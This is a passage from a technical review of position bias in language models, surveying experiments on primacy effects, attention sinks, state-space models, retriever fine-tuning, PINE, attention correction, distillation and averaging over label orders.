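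Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to the "autoregressive" design of GPT-2 and the recurrent network. But T5 also writes its answer from left to right and did not start at the top, so writing this way is not enough to cause primacy. This suggests that the difference comes from how the models read the list. T5 reads it in both directions, while GPT-2 and the recurrent network read only from left to right.

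The recurrent network also shows that primacy does not require a transformer's causal mask. It reads in order because it processes one word after another, so the theorems about how influence accumulates through layers of masked attention don't apply to it. If primacy comes from reading in one direction, the mask is only one way to make a model read that way.

A weakness of the comparison is that the models differ in more than the direction in which they process text. T5 has a separate encoder and represents positions differently from GPT-2, and the recurrent network stores information differently from both. A cleaner test would train the same transformer twice, once with the full causal mask and once with the mask removed only within the list. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that processing text in one direction is necessary for primacy, but they tested only one model that processes it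 in both directions.

The pre-trained T5 3B that Guo and Vosoughi tested also counts against that conclusion, because it favoured early labels. The two T5 models may differ because pre-training can give a preference for early items to an architecture that does not produce one by itself. That preference could come from the human text or from the task of filling in missing stretches of it. However, the two experiments used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

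### Disabling the layers with attention sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether attention sinks contribute to primacy. They looked for layers where the positions that could attend to the first token gave it more than 80% of their attention on average. They then disabled attention in those layers of the trained models and repeated the tests.

In free recall, accuracy fell throughout the list, but most at the start. In running span, it did not change significantly. In the combined task, the two GPT-2 models lost their U-shape and recalled words less well from all parts of the list, while Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning. In a further test on GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention to a later position affected only the words around it, but disrupting attention to the first token reduced recall across the whole list.

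The researchers conclude that attention sinks help a model retrieve information from the whole list and that removing them removes primacy. But disabling a layer's attention removes everything it does, not only the sink. Free recall also requires 64 correct words, while running span requires at most seven, so general damage to the model could harm free recall more. Disabling the same number of layers that have no sinks would have been a useful control, but the researchers report no such test.

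The models trained on running span also had sinks, but they recalled the most recent words best. A sink on the first token is therefore not enough to make early words easier to recall. The evidence fits better with sinks supporting some general operation needed for long answers than with sinks specifically favouring early material.

### A primacy effect without attention

Morita removed more of the possible causes. His models read a list of 64, 128 or 256 different random numbers, then a series of test numbers, about half of which were from the list. For each test number, the models had to decide whether it had been in the list. The listed numbers appeared in the test in random order, so Morita describes the task as "statistically balanced". The training contained no human text, and the loss covered only the yes-or-no answers.

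The main model was S4, a structured state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each step it combines the previous summary, h, with the new input, x:

hⱼ = A hⱼ₋₁ + B xⱼ

The matrices A and B determine how much of the old summary remains and how the new input enters it. Both depend on a step size, which controls how fast the summary changes.

In a simplified version, where the summary is a single number, an item k steps old has a weight of e^(−kΔ), where Δ is the step size. At the end of a list of 128 numbers, the first number has a weight of about 2% if the step size is 0.03, and about 88% if it is 0.001. The last number has a weight of 100% in both cases, so the model should remember recent numbers best.

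S4 did the opposite. It recognised the numbers at the beginning of the list most accurately, and for lists of up to 128 numbers, its accuracy on them hardly fell as more test numbers arrived. It was least accurate on the last numbers in the list when they were tested immediately. The pattern held for three mathematical forms of the summary. It also held whether training adjusted A and B or Morita kept them fixed.

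During training, the step sizes concentrated at 0.03 or below. Small steps preserve old items but make neighbouring ones harder to tell apart. This helps explain how S4 could retain the first numbers, but not why it retained them better than the last ones, which Morita leaves unexplained.

The task balances positions but not delays, which may be part of the reason. With 128 numbers and 128 tests, there are 128 ways for a test to come 128 steps after the number it repeats, but only one way for it to come on the next step. S4 was therefore trained on few immediate repeats. But the longest delays were just as rare, and S4 handled those well, so a lack of training examples can't be the whole explanation.

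Morita also trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. It read the same lists in the same order but was about equally accurate at every position, so reading from left to right is not enough to produce a primacy effect. The recurrent network that Salvatore and colleagues trained did show one, but it had to reproduce the list instead of recognising numbers from it. The difference in results could come from the type of network or the task.

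Transformers solved the task perfectly at every list position, even at the hardest settings Morita could run. This rules out a primacy effect on this task but doesn't show whether one would appear on a harder task. The task is easy for transformers because attention can compare a test number with every number in the list. It also tests one number at a time, so the model never has to choose between items, and a transformer could pass it and still choose the first of two equally good labels.

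Mamba, a newer state-space model, also solved Morita's task perfectly, but *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found both primacy and recency effects when Mamba language models had to recall facts from a prompt. The effects were strong when every fact used the same verb, "likes", and varying the verbs improved recall of facts in the middle. Disrupting certain channels of the running summary greatly weakened primacy.

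### Choosing between two identical items

After proving their theorems about the causal mask, Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on a task closer to choosing from a list. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a final item. The model had to give the label of the earlier item that matched the final one. The items were random vectors drawn from 2,048 classes, and the tests used new classes, so the model had to find the answer in the sequence.

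In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places during training. To measure bias, the researchers put the same vector in two places, a and b. In one set of tests, the label at a counted as correct, and in the other, the label at b did. They then calculated

gap = accuracy on [a, b] − accuracy on [b, a]

where the first letter in each bracket marks the correct place. A positive gap means a preference for a. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time when the first place is correct and 30% of the time when the last is correct, the gap is 30 points in favour of the first.

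What Wu and colleagues call retrieval accuracy works more like a test of choice. Both items match the question equally well, so nothing in the content indicates which label is correct. If the two labels differ, the model's accuracy shows how often it chooses each position. The test is therefore comparable to the near-ties in which larger models show their strongest biases.

The networks preferred earlier positions, and the preference grew with more attention layers. It was larger in comparisons involving the first position than in those between the middle and last. A decay mask shifted the preference towards later positions, and RoPE did so more weakly. Both shifts were in the direction the theorems predicted.

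These results support the mask explanation and suggest that primacy does not need human text. They also suggest that it does not need a next-token loss on every position, because the only loss was on the final label. A transformer with neither a mask nor positional encoding could not tell the two places apart, so the gap would have to be zero. The preference in networks without positional encoding must therefore depend on the mask.

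Wu and colleagues also report that these networks have attention sinks on the first token, even though the loss covered only the answer. Rizwan and colleagues had found practically no sink in models trained that way, but they used a different measure. Wu and colleagues counted the share of positions that give a token more than 20% of their attention, out of all the positions that can see it. In a sequence of 17 tokens, even attention would already give the first token a score of 4/17, or about 24%, because each of the first four positions has at most four tokens to attend to. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that training produced a sink.

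### Planting the answers in one place

The next experiments varied the position of the matching item in the training data. It was always first, always in the middle, always last, or first and last equally often. The researchers trained two-layer networks with and without a causal mask, and with and without positional encoding.

| Place of the answer in training | Causal mask, no positional encoding | Positional encoding, with or without the mask |
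|---|---|---|
| First | favours the start | favours the start |
| Middle | favours the start | favours the middle |
| Last | favours the start | favours the end |
| First and last | favours the start | favours both ends |

Networks with positional encoding learned whichever bias was in the data, even when they had a causal mask. Without positional encoding, the causal mask let them learn a bias towards the start but not towards the end.

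A U-shape appeared only when the training answers were split between the two ends, with accuracy slightly higher at the beginning. This is not surprising, since the networks had not been trained to find answers in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues produced a U-shape without extra training on early words, so the same curve can arise in more than one way.

The planted patterns were also far stronger than anything likely in ordinary text. Training on data where the answer is always last shows that data can reverse the bias, but not how strong a pattern in real text would have to be to do the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that important information in human writing may often appear at the beginning and end, but they note that its distribution in natural language is still unclear.

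### Training retrievers to favour the beginning, middle or end

Larger models can also learn a new direction of bias from data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) studies dense retrievers, which search a collection by turning the query and each document into vectors and ranking the documents by similarity to the query. Many retrievers rank a document lower when the relevant passage comes late in it. The researchers fine-tuned eight existing models instead of training them from scratch, so every model had already learned from human text.

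The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one part could answer. Three other models checked the queries, and the researchers kept only those that all three clearly matched to the intended part. They then made four training sets of about 41,000 queries each, with the same mix of document lengths. The answers were all in the beginning of the article in the first set, the middle in the second and the end in the third. The fourth set had equal numbers of each.

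Four of the eight models are autoregressive language models with a causal mask: GPT-2-medium, BLOOM-560M, TinyLlama-NoPE and Qwen3-0.6B. The other four, BERT-base, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT, process text in both directions. The autoregressive models don't generate text when used as retrievers, but they still process each document from left to right, and the document's vector comes from its last token.

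All eight models ranked documents best when the relevant passage was in the same position as in training. Rankings could score from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document was nearer the top. When the answer was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training with relevant passages at the beginning of documents and 0.415 after training with them at the end. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively.

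The researchers measured sensitivity to position as

1 − (score at the worst position / score at the best position)

The result is 0 for a model that does equally well everywhere. On short passages, three of the autoregressive models had these sensitivities:

| Model | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
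| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Balanced training greatly reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. On these passages, five of the eight models had their highest average scores after balanced training, and the other three came within 0.007 of their best.

An article often begins with a summary, so an effect of content could have been mistaken for an effect of position. To check this, the researchers moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document and left the other text unchanged. For the two models they tested, one of each reading type, position explained 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores after training on a single part. After balanced training, it explained at most 2.1%, and moving the passage changed the score by less than one percentage point.

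Fine-tuning could also reverse an existing tendency. The researchers removed one part of a document at a time and measured how much Qwen3-0.6B's vector changed:

| Training | Beginning removed | Middle removed | End removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| On beginnings | 0.257 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| On ends | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.278 |
| On all three | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

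The model initially relied most on the end of the document, probably in part because its document vector comes from the last token. Training on beginnings moved that emphasis to the start. Other models kept some of their earlier tendencies. When the researchers moved a relevant passage through a document, GPT-2-medium's query and document vectors were most similar with the passage at the end, even after training on beginnings.

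TinyLlama-NoPE learned to favour the end despite having no positional encoding. Wu and colleagues' small networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding could learn a bias only towards the start. TinyLlama-NoPE is much larger and pre-trained, and taking the document vector from the last token may have helped. The limit may therefore not apply to larger models. In BERT, which has no causal mask, removing the positional encoding almost eliminated the learned preference for either end.

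Yu and colleagues also point to a source of early bias in real training data. In MS MARCO, which developers often use to train retrievers, the relevant passages mostly appear near the beginning of documents. News articles also tend to put the main facts first. Both patterns concern the position of information within a document rather than the position of the best option in a list.

The retriever results show that a causal mask does not fix the direction of a bias and that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can reverse it. Differences in training data could therefore help explain why chat models with the same kind of mask favour opposite ends of a list. The results don't show that this happened in ChatGPT, because retrievers learn by comparing vectors and do not choose among labels in a prompt. Position also predicted relevance perfectly in most of these training sets. A closer test would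 fine-tune three copies of one chat model on label lists, with the correct label always near the top for one copy, always near the bottom for another and evenly spread for the third. Each copy would then be tested on shuffled lists of equally suitable labels.

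## Whether early attention causes early choices

The training experiments show what can push a small model towards one end of its input, but they don't explain why a large trained model picks Label 1. Measuring the large model's attention isn't enough, because the model might attend to the first item and choose it for unrelated reasons. A better test is to change something inside the model and check whether its choices change.

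### Features tied to the first example

*Understanding Primacy Effects in Large Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Cho and Hockenmaier, 2026) reports a test of this kind on few-shot classification. A few-shot prompt contains several examples, each a text with its correct label, followed by the text to classify. The primacy effect studied in the paper is the extra weight a model gives to the first example.

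Each vector inside a model mixes many pieces of information, so its individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few "features":

features: f = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a strength, f, and a fixed direction, d. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

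A feature that responds to the first example may still have no effect on the answer. A researcher can test for an effect by subtracting the feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the vector and letting the model continue. Another test is to add a feature. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* reports that adding certain features made the small model Gemma 1 2B carry out a task without any worked examples.

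Cho and Hockenmaier propose that models reserve a "Dedicated Primacy Subspace", a set of directions that encodes the meaning of the first example and affects how the model processes the rest. They describe affirmative features, which encode support for the first example's label, and contrastive features, which emphasise the alternatives when later inputs contradict that label. If the first example were a film review labelled "positive", a contrastive feature might respond to a later, clearly negative review.

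In intervention experiments, some of these features had causal effects linked to primacy. This is direct evidence that a model's special treatment of the first example can affect its output. The other features may only register which example came first. The contrastive features could push the model away from the first label by emphasising alternatives, so a model can treat the first example as special without always favouring its label.

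The result may not carry over to label lists, because a worked example shows the correct answer for some text, while Label 1 is only a candidate. The features also come from a trained model, so studying them can't show whether human text, the training loss or the mask produced them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder's feature for a broad concept such as "math" can split into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry", and that this splitting is not robust. A "first example" feature might therefore miss some of the cases it appears to cover.

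### Letting the options read one another

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed how a trained model processes its input, without retraining it, in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. They traced position bias to two parts of the transformer, the causal mask and the positional encoding, because the other operations treat a token the same way whatever its position. Their method, PINE, changes both parts for a set of "documents", meaning any items whose order should not matter, such as search results or competing answers.

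First, PINE lets every document attend to every other document. Within each document, the mask stays causal, so the model can still distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Second, PINE replaces the original order of the documents with one based on importance. For each document, it calculates how much attention that document would give to each of the others without positional encoding, adjusted for their length. It then assigns new positions, with the document itself last and the others before it, from least to most important. Each document therefore has its own ordering of the others, and the text after the documents gets an ordering in the same way.

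Neither step uses the original order, so if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on that order, the vectors leaving it don't either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved by induction that the final output doesn't depend on it either, provided PINE operates in every layer and attention head. The proof covers the order of the documents but not their contents, so a preference for the number 1 could remain if the numbers were part of the items.

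They tested PINE on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy on its reasoning questions. The third column of figures is the average of the first two, which is the expected accuracy if the answers were in random order.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Reported for random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
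| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But for both Llama models, the random-order score is lower than the score for either fixed order. Every pair appears in one order or the other, so shuffling alone should not produce this. Compared with the average of the two fixed orders, PINE gains about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B, almost nothing for Llama 3 8B, and about 5 to 8 points for the three Qwen models in the table.

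PINE had less effect on finding information. It raised Llama 3 70B's average accuracy by 1.2 points when the model answered a question from 10 documents, but lowered it by 2.0 points when there were 20. Processing with PINE took about twice as long as normal for two answers and about eight times as long for 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised the code.

PINE's success shows that the bias depends on information about order reaching the model through the mask and the positional encoding. Without that information, a model can't favour the first option, whether the preference came from human writing, the training loss or the mask. PINE's success therefore doesn't identify the origin of the bias or explain why a model with that information favours one end of the list.

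One of the comparison methods is more informative about the mask because it stopped the second answer from attending to the first but left the positional encoding in place. If the model prefers the first answer because the second attends to it, this change should weaken that preference.

| Model | Attention between answers | Correct when better answer first | Correct when better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
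| Llama 3 8B | normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Blocking the path between the two answers turned Llama's preference for the first into a strong preference for the second, as the mask explanation would predict. But it increased Qwen's preference for the first answer, from a gap of 7.8 points to 16.6. Both models have a causal mask and rotary encoding, so the same path seems to favour different positions in different trained models. Some of the change may be a side effect, because the models had never processed text with this path blocked and both became less accurate overall.

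These results come closest to a direct test of whether masked attention between options causes early choices, but they cover only two models. In the retrieval task, blocking attention between documents generally hurt performance most when the relevant document came early. This fits the theory that the mask favours early material, but the task involves finding an answer rather than choosing among alternatives.

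### Subtracting the positional part of attention

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) corrected the attention weights without changing the mask. They first gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, questions with 20 documents each. The model gave more attention to documents at the start and end, even after the researchers shuffled them. Among the questions it got wrong when the relevant document was in tenth place, 74% of its answers most resembled a document in the half that received more attention.

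That is only a correlation, so they tried to separate the two influences on attention with a simple model:

attention = relevance of the document + bias of its place + noise

To measure the bias, the researchers put the same dummy document in each place and recorded how much attention it received. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document in the same place gives an estimate of the real document's relevance. Suppose the document in first place receives 0.09 and the dummy receives 0.08 there, while the document in tenth place receives 0.05 and the dummy 0.02. The first document gets more attention, but the tenth has a higher estimated relevance, 0.03 compared with 0.01.

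The correction showed that the model's attention had often reflected which document was relevant. When that document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three 21% of the time by ordinary attention and 68% of the time by corrected attention.

Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention among the documents according to each document's estimated relevance while the model wrote its answer. They tested Vicuna and Tulu-2-7B on two sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the relevant document was in the middle, and improved in 22 of 24 comparisons across all positions.

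Hsieh and colleagues changed the attention and accuracy changed with it, which is causal evidence that attention affects which documents a model uses. But their correction both removes the effect of position and directs attention towards relevant documents, and the second change could help even a model with no position bias. They also say the root cause of the attention bias remains unclear and could lie in the training text, the architecture or the optimisation process.

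A related experiment suggests that correcting for position is only part of what helps. In *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, an automated research system reordered documents by how much attention they received, placing the most-attended last. For a version of Llama 2 with a strong recency bias, one round of sorting raised accuracy from 35.8% to 47.2%. One round using attention corrected for position reached 55.8%, but five rounds without the correction reached 70.7%. On a second model, the correction made no difference. The system also tuned the correction on the same questions it used for testing, so the gain on the first model may be overstated.

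The link with attention looks weaker for choice. Lin and colleagues found that their models favoured early candidates without giving them more attention. This preference could be extreme in long lists. When Llama-3.1-8B chose a medical diagnosis from 160 options, 81% of its answers came from the first fifth of the list.

Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the correct one at different points. The later it appeared, the less probability the model gave it, and the more often the model stuck with the wrong option it had preferred before the insertion. They interpret this as early preferences becoming harder to overturn. A simpler explanation could be that every late option gets a lower score and therefore loses to whichever wrong option was already strongest. Neither explanation requires the early options to receive more attention.

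*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an intervention on preference itself in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that detect position from a model's internal vectors, and then removed the directions the probes found. This reduced position bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

These reward models were therefore using an internal signal of position to score answers. Most of them favoured the first choice over the last, but DeBERTa, which reads in both directions, strongly favoured the last. A model can evidently use a position signal to favour either end. The sink experiment by Salvatore and colleagues doesn't show how that signal relates to attention sinks, because it measured recall instead of choice.

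### Training the difference away

Developers can also reduce position bias by training the model further. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a model's performance at its best position to improve its performance at the others. Their method is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher model's output. Here the teacher and the student start as the same model.

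For questions with 20 documents, the teacher saw the relevant document in first place, where the models did best. The student saw the same documents with the relevant one elsewhere, and learned to give each word of the teacher's answer the same probabilities as the teacher did. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives the right word a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, with the rest on one other word, the loss is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3), or about 0.33. It falls to zero when the probabilities match. Positions where the student differed most from the teacher counted for more. A second loss kept the model from getting worse when the document was already in first place.

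The table shows accuracy on one set of questions, by the position of the relevant document.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 72.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B, after | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, before | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, after | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% |

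The gap between the best and worst positions fell from 11.8 points to 2.8 for Mistral and from 16.7 to 2.6 for Qwen, though scores in the first position dropped by a few points. Training on only 250 examples brought Mistral's average to 70.2%. Mistral's gap also fell from 17.8 points to 3.0 on inputs of 50 documents, although it had trained on inputs of only 20.

After training, the models' attention followed the relevant document as its position changed. The causal mask and the positional encoding had not changed, so a modest amount of training can largely offset any bias they create in this task. This counts against the idea that the mask makes a strong bias unavoidable. It doesn't show that the training data caused the bias, because the same training could either compensate for a bias built into the architecture or undo one learned from text.

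The best position also depended on the task. For questions that required combining two documents, Wang, Xiong and colleagues used the last two places for the teacher, because models generally did best there. Qwen2.5-7B answered 38.4% of these questions correctly when the two documents were near the end of the list, and 26.8% when they were apart and nearer the middle. Training reduced the model's largest gap between positions from 11.6 points to 4.8. A fixed advantage for early material would not explain why the same kind of model does best with material first in one task and last in another.

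None of this training involved choosing among equally good options, so it didn't penalise a habit of picking the first one. A model that learns to find the relevant document wherever it appears might still pick the first label when two fit equally well.

### Averaging over orders

Users can deal with position bias without knowing its cause, by asking the same question with the options in different orders and averaging the probabilities. For n labels, the exact average is

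P(label) = (1/n!) Σ P(label | order)

where the sum runs over all n! possible orders. In that average, every label has spent the same amount of time in every place. If the numbers beside the labels always run from the top, every label has also had every number equally often, so the average removes token bias as well.

The cost grows quickly. Four labels have 24 orders and ten have about 3.6 million. TACRED's 42 labels have about 1.4 × 10⁵¹. Wu, Guo and Yiu present this as their third impossibility theorem: removing the bias exactly by averaging takes n! runs of the model. They also show that a random sample of k orders gives an approximation with

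standard error ≤ 0.5 / √k

The 0.5 is the largest standard deviation that a probability can have, reached when half the orders give the label a probability of 0 and the other half give it 1. In this worst case, 25 orders bring the error down to 0.1, 100 orders to 0.05, and 2,500 to 0.01. (Wu, Guo and Yiu put the last figure at around 10,000, but their own formula gives 2,500.)

Most uses need far fewer orders. If a label's probability varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 100 orders gives an error of 0.01. If one label averages 0.6 and the next averages 0.2, even an error of 0.05 is unlikely to change which label has the highest average.

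Rotating the list takes even fewer runs. Moving the top label to the bottom 42 times puts each of the 42 labels in each place exactly once. But "card arrival" would still follow the same label in nearly every ordering, so rotation is enough if only a label's place matters, but not if the model also compares each label with the one before it.

The theorem's limit applies only to averaging. Wu, Guo and Yiu's proof mentions attention in both directions as another way to remove the effect of order, and PINE uses this method without trying every order. Sorting the labels alphabetically before each query would also make the answer independent of the order a user supplied, with a single run. But labels that begin with A would then always come first, so the model's answers would be consistent but still biased.

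Averaging a model's choices over different label orders can remove position bias without improving accuracy. If a model always picks the top label, whatever the text, and each of 42 labels is on top equally often, every label averages 1/42. That average contains no information about the right answer. Averaging helps accuracy only if the content of the options also affects the model's choices.

In Lin and colleagues' tests with 160 options, combining Llama-3.1-8B's answers over several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 points on both of the tasks they tried, one of which was medical diagnosis. Splitting the options into small groups and having the model choose among the winners in further rounds raised accuracy about as much. The second method works by shortening the lists the model has to compare, so we cannot attribute the gains to balancing the order alone.
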